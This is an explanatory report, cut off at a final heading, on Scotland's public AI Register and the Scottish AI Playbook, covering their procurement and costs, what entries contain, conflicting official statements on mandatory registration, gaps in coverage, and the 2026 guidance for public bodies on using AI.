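# The Scottish AI Register and the Scottish AI Playbook

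## How the Register was built and what an entry contains

A public AI register is a published list of the artificial intelligence systems that public authorities use, with a description of each. People whose medical scans, benefit claims or child protection cases pass through such a system often have no way of knowing it exists, so they cannot ask how it works or object to it. The Scottish AI Register (the Register) is Scotland's attempt to fix this. It is a website where public bodies, such as government agencies, health boards and councils, describe the AI systems they are using, testing or considering.

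The Scottish Government runs the Register. This devolved government controls areas such as health, education and justice, while the UK Parliament at Westminster keeps others. Futurescot, a news outlet covering public-sector technology, pointed out in late 2023 that Westminster keeps AI policy. The Register therefore covers how Scotland's public services use AI and does not regulate the companies that make it.

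The Scottish Government gave its reasons for the register in *Create a Public AI Register for Scotland*, a reform commitment it filed with the Open Government Partnership, an international transparency body. Officials wrote that people had told them they were often not afraid of AI as such but "afraid of it being used without their knowledge", and that they worried just as much about AI making decisions that no human checks. The officials cite no survey for this, though it fits the way they designed the site. A register only partly addresses the first worry, because anyone who looks can find out that a system exists, but nobody receives a notice that a system has handled their own case.

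### From the strategy to the launch

The idea for the Register dates from Scotland's AI strategy of March 2021, which aimed to make the country a leader in "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive" AI. Action 3.9 in the Scottish Government's list was to create a "register of trusted algorithms used in the Scottish public sector". The Scottish AI Alliance, a partnership between the government and The Data Lab, Scotland's innovation centre for data and AI, was responsible for delivering the strategy (Scottish AI Alliance, 2026). The government has since adopted a new strategy for 2026 to 2031.

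The government commissioned the Register through CivTech, its innovation accelerator. In a CivTech challenge, a public body sets out a problem rather than a detailed specification, and companies propose answers. Shortlisted companies are paid to develop their proposals in an exploration stage, and the best then build the product in an intensive period. The 2021 challenge asked how to give citizens "trust and agency" over the use of AI and algorithms in the public sector. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Develop Public Sector Capacity for AI Adoption* lists three aims for it. Children and the wider public should understand AI that helps make decisions about them, and have some say over it. The government and its partners should be able to build the public trust they need to use AI. Citizens should be able to talk with the people who make AI policy and those who build and use AI, so that the systems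 improve.

Saidot, a Finnish start-up that had already worked on the city registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, won the contract. It was concluded on 10 March 2022 at £199,551.67 before VAT, after nine tenders, according to the May 2022 award notice, *How do we give the citizens of Scotland trust and agency* (Scottish Government, 2022). The notice also limits the first dialogue to children, and their parents and carers, and to decisions that affect them. In August 2022 the Scottish Government published a second notice for the same contract, with the same date and price but eleven tenders. That notice also places Saidot in the United States, which is clearly an error, so its count of tenders may also be wrong.

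The Scottish Government disclosed the Register's cost in 2024 in response to a freedom of information request. Its published answer, *Scottish Artificial Intelligence (AI) register, National Strategy for Economic Transformation*, put the cost of the CivTech challenge at £236,989.17, covering exploration, design and delivery. By then the government had paid a further £97,320 under the follow-on contract, which Saidot also won, to manage, develop and maintain the site, bringing the total to £334,309.17. With VAT at 20 per cent, the price in the award notice would be about £239,462, some £2,500 more than the disclosed cost of the challenge, and neither document explains the difference.

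Later contract figures are harder to find. The government told the Open Government Partnership that procurement work to renew the contract was under way, but gave no value. In November 2025 a member of the public asked for the suppliers, costs, contract lengths and renewal dates of all the government's AI systems and services. The government declined because the search would have cost more than the legal limit of £600, according to its *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026). The 2024 total is best read as an out-of-date minimum.

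The site opened in March 2023, in the second year of the strategy, meeting the government's own deadline. Tom Wilkinson, the government's chief data officer, announced it in the Scottish AI Alliance's *Scottish AI Register Launches* as the future "home for public information and dialogue" on public-sector AI. Each entry is a published description of one system, and the site opened with two. The first came from the Scottish Children's Reporter Administration (SCRA), a body in the child protection system. The second described Connecting You Now, a project by the government, the telephone health service NHS 24 and the company Insights Driven to improve disabled people's access to public services. By March 2026 the Alliance counted more than 20 entries.

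### How a system gets onto the Register

The current procedure takes up one short page of the Digital Scotland Service Manual, the Scottish Government's online guidance for public bodies that design digital services. As of August 2026, the page, *Record your AI system*, opens with an instruction that bodies "must record relevant AI systems", but official statements conflict over which bodies have to comply.

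A team that wants a new AI system should first search the Register for a similar one, so that two bodies do not pay separately for the same thing. The team then has to record its own system if it is under consideration, in development or testing, or in live use. It completes "the appropriate template", submits it to the government's AI policy team, and keeps the information up to date.

Unusually, the Register includes systems that are still under consideration, so an entry can appear before anyone has written any code, when public objections could still change the plan. This also makes the search for similar systems more useful, because a council can find out that a neighbour is considering a tool as well as whether it has bought one. However, readers have to check each system's stage before they draw any conclusion from its presence. The procedure has no approval stage, so an entry does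 not mean that anybody has vetted the system, although the strategy's phrase "trusted algorithms" suggests that it does.

The manual does not define "relevant". The government came closest to defining it in its 22 December 2025 reply to the November 2025 request, where it wrote that bodies should record all AI use that is "not being centrally delivered", or that is under development and perhaps not yet fully live. On one reading, a general-purpose assistant that the government supplies centrally to its staff would need no entry, but the reply gives no examples. The phrase "the appropriate template" implies that there is more than one, but the manual does not list the fields of any.

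The procedure also has no step in which the policy team, or anyone else outside the public body, checks the submission against the system itself. The manual sets no interval for updates and no consequence for leaving an entry out of date. Someone on the policy team presumably reads each template before it goes online, and may well send back questions, but that is not an audit of the system. An entry is therefore a public body's own account of what it is doing. This matters more than it might elsewhere because one of the founding aims was to build public trust in AI, and a body that wants trust has some reason to describe its system favourably.

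### What an entry tells the public

Entries come at two depths. *Scottish AI Register* (2025), a description on the UK Government's website, distinguishes general accounts for readers who want to understand how AI works from more detailed information for those who already know the technology. Between them, the Alliance's account of the launch and its 2026 report give the following contents:

- the purpose of the system: what it does and why it exists
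- the data it relies on, including personal data where it uses any
- how the system works and how it arrives at decisions
- where a human oversees it
- an impact assessment, with the risks and biases that might arise and how the body manages them
- who is accountable, and how a person can challenge a decision if something goes wrong
- a point of contact, and a way to ask questions or send comments.

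The Alliance intended entries to follow a system from conception through development and use to retirement. The August 2026 procedure has no separate step for retirement, so coverage of a system's later stages depends on the general instruction to keep information current.

Filling in these headings can change a team's work as well as describe it. Jora Gill of Connecting You Now said at the launch that the risk management section had made the team "reflect deeply on potential data bias and misbehaving AI models" and check its system against guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. This is a supplier's testimonial in a government announcement and should be read with caution, but it does identify which part of the form had the effect. Answering questions about bias before a system goes live could plausibly have the same effect on other teams.

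The feedback function was central to the original design. The CivTech challenge had asked for dialogue, and the Alliance presented the function as a way for public bodies to act on problems that people raise and to improve their systems. Wilkinson invited comments on individual entries and on AI in general. A comment sent through the Register gives the public body someone's opinion but does not count as an appeal. Anyone who wants to overturn a decision has to use whatever complaint or appeal route applies to that service, which the entry should identify.

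It is hard to judge how well the function works. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Scottish AI Register*, a progress report for 2023–24, says staff had only "started the process" of writing guidance on what the Register does and how people can raise concerns. That was up to a year after the public could first use it. The government later told the Open Government Partnership that it planned awareness-raising and feedback sessions once the Register was "fully up and running". None of these accounts gives the number of comments received or an example of a body changing a system because of one.

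The Register's site also has an area that only public-sector teams can use. The Alliance's 2026 report describes it as holding detailed resources on risk and policy, and a shared space where teams can learn from one another. Work on a library of AI risks, policies and technical information began in 2023–24. In the 2024 disclosure, the government said the Register would also become the place where it monitors and records the delivery of its own data science products. Health staff need a traceable record of how they developed and validated a system, and the Alliance reported that recording the key data once, in the Register, saved them effort. Much of the Register's value to public bodies may come from this restricted area, where the public cannot assess it.

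### The move to a new version

The government now wants a slightly different Register from the 2023 version. In its commitment to the Open Government Partnership, it wrote that it was "moving historic use cases from the old to the new product" ("use case" is the official term for an entry on the site). The new product adds governance modules, which take developers through the checks they should complete before they finish a system. The results are then used in the public description. The government said it wanted to connect risk management fully to the development process, so that a team could not easily build a system first and consider its risks only when it came to publish. A written policy was to accompany the tool.

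Progress has been slow. In the September 2025 update to its *Open Government action plan 2021 to 2025*, the Scottish Government reported that the Register was "now in place", but staff were still developing the governance policy and the risk management tool. Wider roll-out across the public sector was to follow once those were ready. In the December 2025 reply, the government was still "in the process of designing" the tool. Business areas were recording and mitigating AI risks locally, and the tool was meant to bring those records together as part of the Register's administration.

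It is unclear whether the government has finished the move. The Alliance praises the non-public area in the public sector chapter of its March 2026 report but does not mention a migration or a new risk tool. The August 2026 procedure, which involves submitting a template to the policy team, looks more like a manual process than one in which developers work through checks inside the system and publish the results from there, though the policy team could be copying the templates into a new product. Still, the risk functions were unfinished at the end of 2025, and the August procedure does not use them.

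### An example: the tool for spotting sexual exploitation

SCRA's entry shows the strengths and shortcomings of an early registration. SCRA employs Children's Reporters, who decide whether a child's case should go to a children's hearing, the Scottish tribunal for child protection and youth justice. They work from the thousands of written reports that SCRA receives from other agencies every year. Signs that someone is sexually exploiting a child may be scattered across several of these reports.

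The proposed tool was called the Indication System for Sexual Exploitation Risk, or ISSER. Futurescot reported in late 2023 that it would help Reporters review the written information they already had about the risk to an individual child, as part of a wider look at patterns in SCRA's data. A reader learns from this which body is responsible, what the tool is for, who would use it, what kind of material it would process, and that SCRA was only investigating the idea. This information is useful to a parent with a case before a hearing, and without the Register it would probably have stayed inside SCRA.

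Neither Futurescot's summary nor the launch announcement explains which past cases would train the system, how it would turn a report into an indication of risk, or what a Reporter who disagrees with it should do. Neither gives an error rate, although errors in both directions are serious. A false alarm could lead to an intrusive inquiry into a family, and a missed case could reassure a Reporter who would otherwise have looked harder. Most of these answers could not have existed in 2023, because there was no system to measure. An entry made when a system is still an idea can disclose what the body intends, but the facts people would most want when challenging a result come later, if the body updates the entry.

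SCRA had been exploring AI with the government's AI unit for 12 months when the Register opened, so that work began around the time Saidot was contracted and briefed to begin with children. SCRA had also considered milder uses, including scheduling hearings and answering questions on its website. A year after the launch, the work had made little progress. The Herald still described the system as a proposal in March 2024. In the Scottish Government's *Increasing AI transparency*, an announcement from the same month, SCRA's chief executive, Neil Hunter, called the work "very early and exploratory". Hunter also said registering had given SCRA access to expertise on ethics, rights and privacy, a benefit that had little to do with the public.

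By February 2026, the Scottish Children's Reporter Administration (SCRA) was considering whether to use AI at all. *A Double-edged Sword* (2026) presents research that SCRA carried out to help it decide. The paper's recommendations include limited use, a thorough weighing of costs and benefits, and transparency. If SCRA did go ahead, it would first have to scan all its written records into searchable form, then develop, train and test a system on them. A tool like ISSER depends on reading those records, so it could hardly have been in service before they were scanned.

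By then SCRA was exploring two other tools, one to help redact sensitive information from reports and one to help Reporters create witness statements. It refers readers to the Register for both, in the report and in the Scottish Children's Reporter Administration's *New research report exploring AI in the Children's Hearings System*. SCRA does not list ISSER with them, or explain there whether it dropped the idea or postponed it. Most likely the project never got past exploration, and SCRA turned to administrative tasks in which mistakes are easier to catch. Other child protection bodies will be tempted by the same idea, and a closing note on why SCRA stopped pursuing it would be more useful to them than the original description.

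## Which bodies have entries and who must register

The Register opened in March 2023 with only two entries, one of them SCRA's. The Scottish AI Alliance called this a "modest number" and expected the launch to bring other early projects to light, but there were still only two entries late that year, according to Futurescot's *Is Scotland ready for artificial intelligence*. By the time of the Alliance's *Impact Report* (2025), which covers April 2024 to March 2025, the Register had 22 entries, 110 users and 8,484 website visits.

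In a March 2026 report on its five years of work, the Scottish AI Alliance (2026) said the Register had "20+" entries and "8,000+" visits. These look like the previous year's figures rounded down. The Register may have grown since then without anyone updating the count, but the Alliance did not indicate this. It also did not explain who counts as a "user", which probably means an official with access to the non-public area. If the 8,484 visits run from the launch to March 2025, they average about 350 a month, which is low for a site meant to inform a country of 5.5 million people.

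It is harder to find out whose systems these are. The Alliance gives totals without a breakdown by type of body or by stage, so its reports do not show how many of the 22 were live systems and how many were ideas. Official accounts confirm entries for SCRA and for Connecting You Now. Futurescot wrote that the supplier had registered Connecting You Now, so it is unclear which of the project's partners is responsible for the entry. SCRA has since pointed readers to the Register for its redaction and witness-statement tools, which brings the number of identifiable systems to four. The Alliance's accounts of the Register do not name any council or regional health board with an entry, or mention Police Scotland, though some of the remaining entries may be theirs.

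### What officials have said about compulsion

Whether a body has to register depends on which official document it reads. The announcement of a mandate came first, and Holyrood's *All public sector use of artificial intelligence to be registered* (2024), a magazine report of it, has the date 28 March. The main statements, in date order, are:

- March 2024: The Scottish Government announced that it would make registration mandatory for any public-sector use of AI, in phases, beginning with its own departments. For the time being, the Register was "currently voluntary".
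- 2023–24 progress report: In *Scottish AI Register*, the Alliance wrote that it had "begun the process of mandating" registration, starting with the core Scottish Government.
- By February 2025: In the Scottish Government's *Public Sector organisations use of digital services*, an answer to a question about search tools, officials wrote that the Register "requires Public Sector organisations to register their use of AI". They did not mention phases.
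- 28 July 2025: In the Scottish Government's *Local Authority digital systems and use of artificial intelligence queries* (2025), officials again called the Register "currently voluntary", but wrote that they expected public bodies to use it. They added that councils faced no expectation or legal requirement to report their AI.
- 22 December 2025: The Scottish Government told another member of the public that ministers "have mandated use of the Register" and that work to expand it across Scotland was continuing.
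- 23 March 2026: Lochhead (2026), the minister who had announced the mandate two years earlier, told the Scottish Parliament's Economy and Fair Work Committee by letter that use of the Register "remains mandated for the public sector".
- March 2026: The Scottish AI Alliance described registration as a "mandatory requirement for the Scottish Government and its core agencies", dating from 2024.
- August 2026: The Scottish Government's service manual had the "must record" instruction, without naming the bodies it applies to.

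The March 2026 report gives two versions of the mandate. In the foreword, Lochhead describes it as covering the whole public sector, but a few pages later the Alliance limits it to the government and its core agencies.

### An instruction from ministers, not a law

Some of these statements are compatible because a ministerial mandate differs from a legal duty. A ministerial mandate is an instruction that ministers can give their own departments and agencies, much as an employer sets rules for staff. A legal duty would need an Act, regulations, or a formal direction under ministers' existing powers, and a court could enforce it. The Register can therefore be mandatory for civil servants, because ministers have told them to use it, and voluntary in the sense that no law requires it.

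This explains most of the July 2025 answer, which responded to questions about councils. However, officials called the whole Register voluntary, with no exception for government departments, sixteen months after ministers had promised to start with those departments. The more likely explanation is that the officials were thinking of bodies outside central government and worded their answer too broadly. Ministers might instead have issued the instruction only between July and December 2025, but Lochhead's word "remains" and the Alliance's date of 2024 both suggest they issued it earlier.

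The distinction does not settle which bodies the mandate covers. The Alliance's narrow version is more believable because it matches the government's own account of the roll-out in July 2025, while the broad version matches the policy's eventual aim. On this reading, departments and agencies are instructed to register, other public bodies are expected to, and councils may choose to. Lochhead's claim in the letter that the mandate keeps ethical AI practice "transparent and accountable across the public sector" was an overstatement, because eight months earlier officials had written that councils did not have to report their AI. Even the narrow version leaves unclear which agencies are covered, since the Alliance does not list the "core agencies" and the July answer refers to "immediate agencies" instead.

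Ministers and officials cited no Act, regulation or formal direction in any of these statements. They gave no deadline for any phase and no penalty for a missing entry, and they described no way of checking for missing entries. In 2024 someone asked for all the discussion and analysis behind the decision to make registration mandatory. The Scottish Government replied that there had been no discussions or internal correspondence about becoming the first part of the UK to do this. It attributed the announcement to "increasing awareness of the potential impact of AI on Scottish citizens" and a wish to lead on open government. Officials may have read the request as being only about becoming first, but the reply was an obvious place to mention a legal basis or an enforcement plan if one had existed.

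Registration could still become a statutory duty. In *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031*, the Scottish Government promises a report by 2027 on whether Scotland needs AI regulation and how far it should go, and a review of whether particular sectors need extra safeguards where AI affects devolved areas. But the action plan mentions the Register only once, as a support for an existing plan for digital public services, and does not connect it with the report or the review.

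### Why councils and health boards are different

Councils run schools, social care and housing services, so a register without them would miss many of the decisions that matter most to individuals. The government says it does not direct them because of the Verity House Agreement, which it reached in June 2023 with COSLA, which represents Scotland's councils. The two sides present it as a partnership agreement in the Scottish Government's *New Deal with Local Government*, so it is a political commitment rather than a law. The central maxim in COSLA's *Verity House Agreement* (2023) is "local by default, national by agreement".

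In its July 2025 answer, the Scottish Government took this to mean that councils have full and exclusive powers unless the law provides otherwise, and that ministers cannot direct them unilaterally. It applied the same reasoning to all council technology, not only AI. Councils have no duty to report AI, or to tell the government how many digital systems they run, what types they are, or what security weaknesses they have.

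The agreement explains why ministers have not ordered councils to register, but it leaves at least two other routes open. The Scottish Parliament could legislate, since the government's summary of councils' powers allows for exceptions in law. Ministers could also ask COSLA to accept a common rule on registration, which is presumably the purpose of "national by agreement". The government's statements about the Register do not mention that either has been tried.

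Some councils are making their own arrangements. The City of Edinburgh Council's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* (Brown, 2026) sets out a procedure in which a Data Ethics Board with an independent chair considers each AI proposal twice, before and after the usual data protection, security and impact assessments. The board reviews every approved system at least once a year. Council staff also maintain and publish a register of the AI tools they have authorised. This is stricter than the national procedure. However, the policy's governance rules include no step for the Scottish AI Register, so a resident who wants to know what AI the council uses may have to look in two places.

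The Verity House Agreement does not cover health boards, and ministers already have legal powers to direct them. In July 2025 officials explained that "resource constraints" had led them to concentrate on the Scottish Government and its immediate agencies, and that they intended to start raising awareness among all public bodies "in the next few months". By then the Register had been open for more than two years. The Scottish AI Alliance's 2024–25 report describes promotion through its own channels and, within government, on the intranet and learning platforms and at staff events. This promotion would have done little to reach a hospital department buying a diagnostic tool.

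Mia, an AI tool for diagnosing breast cancer, illustrates this gap. When ministers announced the mandate in March 2024, they cited NHS Grampian's pilot of Mia as an example of AI already in use in the public sector. They did not say that Mia had an entry, and the two registrants they quoted were SCRA and Connecting You Now. Gerald Lip, clinical director of the breast screening programme in the north east, welcomed the "visibility of tools and usage" in Futurescot's *Public sector use of AI in Scotland must be registered says minister*, but did not mention an entry either. Mia may have had an entry, but NHS Grampian was not obliged to create one, because registration was voluntary and the mandate's first phase covered only government departments.

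### What can go unregistered

Even a body that follows the instruction can leave much of its AI off the Register, because "centrally delivered" tools are exempt. Disclosure Scotland, the agency that carries out criminal record checks, is a possible example. In the Scottish Government's *Disclosure Scotland's use of artificial intelligence (AI) technology*, an undated answer whose reference number suggests a request from September 2025, the agency stated that it had no AI systems in use or on trial, although it had Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, as part of a software package from the core Scottish Government.

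Disclosure Scotland did not record which of its teams used Copilot. It wrote that it had no need to do so for "individual ad-hoc use" in everyday administrative tasks, though it had given staff rules for handling data safely. This position is defensible, since an entry for every drafted email would make the systems people care about harder to find. But staff can use the same assistant to tidy up the minutes of a meeting or to summarise the evidence in someone's case, and if nobody records how they use it, nobody is likely to notice when they move from the first task to the second.

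ScotRedact is a more specialised example. Lochhead told the committee that the government's automation team had deployed it across the Scottish Government to find personal information in documents, so that staff could redact them more quickly. A person always makes the final decision. ScotRedact would need no entry under the plain meaning of "centrally delivered", even though it works on documents about identifiable people. Lochhead did not say whether it has one. The same team is responsible for rolling out AI-enabled services at scale, so if officials apply the exclusion literally, it could cover a growing share of the government's AI.

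The government does not appear to have a complete internal list. In October 2025 the Scottish Government (2026) declined, because of the cost, to list the AI tools it was using or testing. The information was "dispersed across various departments" with no central store. If the Register had covered everything in core government, officials could have answered much of the request by pointing to it, as they did in the December answer, where they added that no other central register existed. However, the October request also asked which departments used each tool, and it did not exclude general-purpose assistants. Lochhead later called the Register the "best overview" of the government's internal use of AI, which is probably true compared with the alternatives but does not mean the overview is complete.

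Other systems become public only when somebody asks about them. In September 2025, Registers of Scotland, which keeps the country's land register, received the same list of questions as the government. *Use of AI at RoS* (2025) includes a summary of the AI technology the body uses, and its staff wrote that they had assessed the risks and that people review the AI's output. They did not refer the requester to the Scottish AI Register. A public body with up-to-date entries would have had good reason to mention them, but the omission does not prove that Registers of Scotland had no entries.

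Registers of Scotland also withheld its full risk assessments. It argued that publishing them could discourage staff from being candid and expose weaknesses to attackers, and that these harms outweighed the public interest in openness. A Register entry requires an account of the risks and how the body manages them, but not the full internal assessment. A public body could therefore accept these arguments and still register, though it would probably write a more guarded entry.

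Staff also use AI far more than one might expect from the number of entries. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports on a November 2026 Futurescot survey of 130 people working in government directorates and agencies, councils, health boards, emergency services, education and the third sector (charities and similar organisations). Of these, 52 per cent used tools approved by their employer at least weekly, and another 23 per cent did so occasionally. Among the 98 users of approved tools, 94 named Copilot, ten ChatGPT Enterprise, seven Google Gemini and four Claude. Some 21 per cent of all respondents said they used personal, unapproved tools for work at least occasionally, including almost one in five of those who thought their organisation's rules were clear.

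The survey is too small and too mixed to give reliable rates for the public sector. Even a random sample of 130 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the weekly figure, and people willing to answer 63 questions about AI may well have stronger views on it than their colleagues. Some respondents also worked for organisations that the Register does not cover. The results also do not show that public bodies are ignoring the mandate. Using an approved copy of Copilot to draft a letter probably needs no entry, and someone who pastes text into a personal ChatGPT account may be breaking their employer's rules even though the employer has no system to register. O'Sullivan found that respondents barely mentioned specialist and in-house tools, the kind the Register is best suited to describing.

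## What the Playbook advises and what guidance public bodies now follow

The Scottish AI Playbook is a free collection of guidance for organisations that want to adopt AI responsibly. The Scottish AI Alliance produced it under the same 2021 strategy as the Register, but it is voluntary and does not require organisations to publish anything. Since October 2024 the Alliance has aimed it mainly at businesses and charities. Public bodies have had separate guidance from the Scottish Government since August 2026.

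### From an open library to a guide for business

The Scottish Government first promised the Playbook in its 2021 *Artificial intelligence strategy*, describing it as an "open and practical guide to how we do AI in Scotland". The government intended it for universities, industry, charities and the public sector.

The Alliance commissioned workshops that autumn to find out what these groups needed. *Scottish AI Playbook* (Synnott, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2021) covers six groups: educators, researchers, entrepreneurs, business users, the third sector and the public sector. No workshop had more than eight participants and some had only four, so the consultants warned that the results were indicative. Public procurement came up repeatedly. Participants wanted AI-specific buying guidance for public bodies, a simpler process, and perhaps a central service to handle information governance. They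 also wanted case studies of failures as well as successes, and asked how the material would stay up to date.

The Alliance decided that no single document could suit all six groups and chose a wiki, a website whose users can add and edit pages. The site that opened on 30 March 2022 was only a launch page with a countdown and an invitation to submit content, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Scottish AI Playbook*, its report on the strategy's first year. The Alliance's second-year *Scottish AI Playbook* report records that the wiki opened in late July, a month later than planned. Six partner organisations and a small group of volunteer editors helped to fill it.

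The Scottish AI Alliance surveyed the public about the Playbook in November 2023 and received 18 responses, according to its *Scottish AI Playbook* update for 2023–24, so few people seem to have felt strongly about it. Half the respondents had visited the Playbook before, and 44 per cent, or about eight people, thought a wiki was the best format. Staff also compared 40 other playbooks and proposed moving to a suite of guides for different sectors, with government still among the intended users.

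The version the Scottish AI Alliance released in October 2024 was narrower. Its home page, *Welcome to the Scottish AI Playbook*, is headed "Scotland's AI Support and Resource Hub for Business", although the text below also mentions policymakers. In *Trustworthy, ethical and inclusive* (2026), the Alliance's report on its five years of work, staff explained that a one-stop entry point for everybody had become a more focused resource for organisations at an early stage with AI.

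### What the Playbook contains

The core guide sets out Scotland's approach to AI and how an organisation can put it into practice. It takes 30 to 45 minutes to read, according to Find Business Support's *Scottish AI Playbook* (2025), a listing on the government's business site. It comes with a glossary and an introductory guide, which ends with step-by-step instructions for adopting AI. Thomas (2024) explains in *Introducing AI* that the introductory guide exists because AI has no single accepted definition, and the confusion makes it harder to use AI effectively and ethically.

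The AI Maturity Framework is a six-stage roadmap for businesses. The Scottish AI Alliance's 2024–25 report names only the first and last stages, discovery and "full transformation and innovation", and does not explain what an organisation must do to move from one stage to the next. Those criteria matter more than the stage names, because without them a business could mistake buying more AI for progress.

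The Alliance added the framework and four "hubs" of advice after March 2025, judging by Turner's *Scottish AI Alliance Sigificantly Expands AI Guidance Platform*. Futurescot's *Scottish AI Alliance launches new practical tools and guidance* describes the hubs as follows:

- Responsible AI Procurement: making informed and ethical decisions when acquiring AI tools
- Governance and Regulation: meeting legal and ethical standards while the business grows
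- AI Training and Skills: finding gaps in staff skills and filling them
- People and Culture: building a workplace that welcomes AI and encourages innovation.

Much of the rest comes from other organisations. By the 2024–25 report, the Alliance had collected 23 resources from 16 partners, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations. One of these resources is the *Data protection audit framework*, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote so that organisations could check their own compliance with the law. It has nine toolkits, one on AI and the others on subjects such as security, data sharing and personal data breaches. Each toolkit has a tracker in which staff record what they need to fix. The ICO recommends the framework for large organisations and offers smaller ones a simpler self-assessment,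 listed in the ICO's *Resources*.

The case studies range from Scottish companies such as Gigged.AI and Exception to the *Financial Times*. The Alliance created them because businesses had asked for examples of best practice, and it calls them "success stories". The 2021 participants also wanted readers to know that AI systems need constant monitoring and that a project can take two or three times longer than expected. Success stories are a poor guide to either problem, and a small organisation deciding whether to spend scarce money probably needs examples of failure more.

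### Following one purchase through the advice

A small housing charity that wants to buy a tool to read emails and flag the urgent ones, for example, could start with the core guide and the introductory guide, then use the maturity framework to judge how ready it is. The Alliance stresses that deciding against AI can be a valid business decision, so the charity might stop there and hire a part-time administrator instead.

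If the charity goes ahead, the manager should consult the procurement hub before choosing a supplier, and the governance hub for the charity's legal obligations. Because the emails will contain personal information, the manager should also use the ICO's self-assessment for small organisations and its toolkit for assessing AI's risks to people's rights. The training and culture hubs cover the staff who will use the tool. A charity that still needs help can consult the Alliance's directory of more than 50 support providers, which Alliance staff compiled after finding that small businesses did not know where to get help.

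In its descriptions of these resources, the Alliance does not ask the charity to publish what it has bought, how the tool ranks emails or how often it misses an urgent one. Find Business Support invites organisations to share their experiences to help other adopters, but this is optional. Data protection law requires the charity to tell people how it uses their personal data, regardless of the Playbook.

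The Playbook contains little more about disclosure. Its library includes the *Scottish AI Register*, but describes it as something to read and comment on, without mentioning that public bodies should add their own systems.

The library also directs public buyers to the Scottish Government's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Scottish Public Procurement*, which partly provides what the 2021 workshops had asked for. The government announced it on 18 September 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance* (2024). The Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* allows both buyers and bidders to use AI during procurement, provided that public bodies take "proportionate actions" to limit the risks. The advice for suppliers is mostly about writing bids. Officials published an AI-written bid for a catering contract as a warning, because it contained several paragraphs on equality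 but no substantive detail about how the company would deliver the service.

The Scottish Government still uses parts of the Alliance's work in this advice. It gives public buyers the Alliance's definition of AI, and *What Do Bidders Need to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* lists the Playbook as further reading. That undated page still describes the Playbook as a wiki, but its summary of the AI strategy matches the 2026 version, so whoever revised the page apparently did not notice that the Playbook had changed. The page also describes the Register as mandatory "initially on a non-statutory basis" for all government departments and agencies, which supports the narrower reading of the ministerial mandate.

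### Downloads and visits

The Alliance's 2024–25 report recorded 642 downloads of the core guide since October 2024, 228 of the glossary and 183 of the introductory guide. Six workshops had reached about 200 businesses and organisations, and the online community had 124 members. By March 2026 the Alliance had counted more than 15,000 visits to the Playbook's website and more than 40 workshops for businesses.

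These figures measure interest rather than changes in practice. One download might reach a whole company or go unread, and the same person can account for many visits. Neither report includes a follow-up on whether organisations then changed what they did, for example by questioning a supplier more closely, writing an AI policy or turning a product down. The Alliance did write that the NHS Knowledge Network had used the core guide as guidance for implementing AI, but it did not say what the network did differently as a result.

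The best evidence of influence is a handful of testimonials. One person at a workshop in Renfrewshire had thought of AI mainly in terms of efficiency and left intending to prioritise ethics in an action plan. Jane Mackinnon of Community Enterprise, which supports charities, credited the Alliance with helping her organisation develop its AI strategy. Both accounts are believable, but the Alliance selected them for reports on its own success, and the first describes a plan rather than something the organisation had done.

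### Who maintains the Playbook now

It is unclear who maintains the Playbook. The Alliance's programme ended in March 2026. In their closing report, its staff wrote about the Playbook in the past tense and did not name anyone to take it over. They directed readers to the website of AI Scotland, which runs programmes under the new strategy. The Scottish Government has promised AI Scotland an independent expert advisory board by 2027, but did not mention the Playbook in that promise.

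AI Scotland is the most likely successor to the Alliance. The Data Lab is another candidate, since it was half of the Alliance and its community team ran the Playbook's online group. Find Business Support still credits the Alliance and the government and promises regular updates. The people who asked in 2021 how the guidance would be kept current were right to worry. Until an organisation publicly agrees to maintain it, readers should check the date of any legal advice it contains.

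### The August 2026 guidance for public bodies

The government's own guidance for public bodies is in the Digital Scotland Service Manual. The government's Public Sector AI Team wrote the guidance for policy staff, service designers, operational teams and senior leaders as well as digital specialists. Fairless (2026), the government's head of digital citizen policy, announced it on 31 August in *New Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance available for Scottish public sector*. Fairless wanted a single trusted source because officials faced so much scattered advice that they struggled to know where to start.

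The central rule in the Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* is that people remain responsible for decisions, even when AI has contributed to them. A public body should arrange "meaningful human review" of any AI that might affect a person or a public service. The people responsible for the service should be able to understand, challenge and override the AI's outputs. Staff should not assume that an output is correct, and should consider whether the system could introduce bias or threaten privacy, security or equality.

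Public bodies should also avoid relying on AI "where decisions cannot be explained or properly reviewed". For example, a council officer who uses AI to summarise a housing application can compare the summary with the application, correct it and give reasons for the decision. But if the tool produced only a priority score, and nobody could find out what had raised or lowered it, the council should not rely on that score. The government asks staff to understand how a system produces its outputs only "where possible". It therefore does not seem to rule out language models, whose inner workings even their developers cannot fully explain, as long as staff can explain the decisions they make with them.

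The government does not define "meaningful". An officer who approves 200 recommendations in an afternoon is technically reviewing them, and the principles set no minimum time, sample or rate of disagreement to distinguish this from a real check.

On openness, the government wants people to understand when a public body is using AI and how it may affect them. A body should be able to explain:

- why it is using AI
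- what it is using AI for
- how the outputs contribute to decisions
- what safeguards are in place.

A body could meet this standard by having good answers ready for anyone who asks, without publishing them, but this would help only people who already suspect that AI is involved. The guidance requires a written record only through the Register, where the Scottish Government instructs bodies to record relevant systems.

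Other pages are more practical. The government advises teams to start with the problem and choose a simpler solution if one would work. It accepts that "choosing not to use AI can be the right decision", as quoted in Holyrood's *National guidance cautions Scottish public sector on AI use* (2026). The Scottish Government's *Using large language models (LLMs)* says staff who write public content with language models should record their prompts and outputs. That is a higher standard than Disclosure Scotland applied to everyday use of Copilot, although the advice covers only published content. Teams can also ask the government for early advice on whether AI suits their service. The training in the Scottish Government's *Further guidance and support* is less impressive, because all three courses are about data and none has AI in its title. Fairless described the guidance as a first release that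 her colleagues would expand, so this may improve.

### Interim guidance for health and social care

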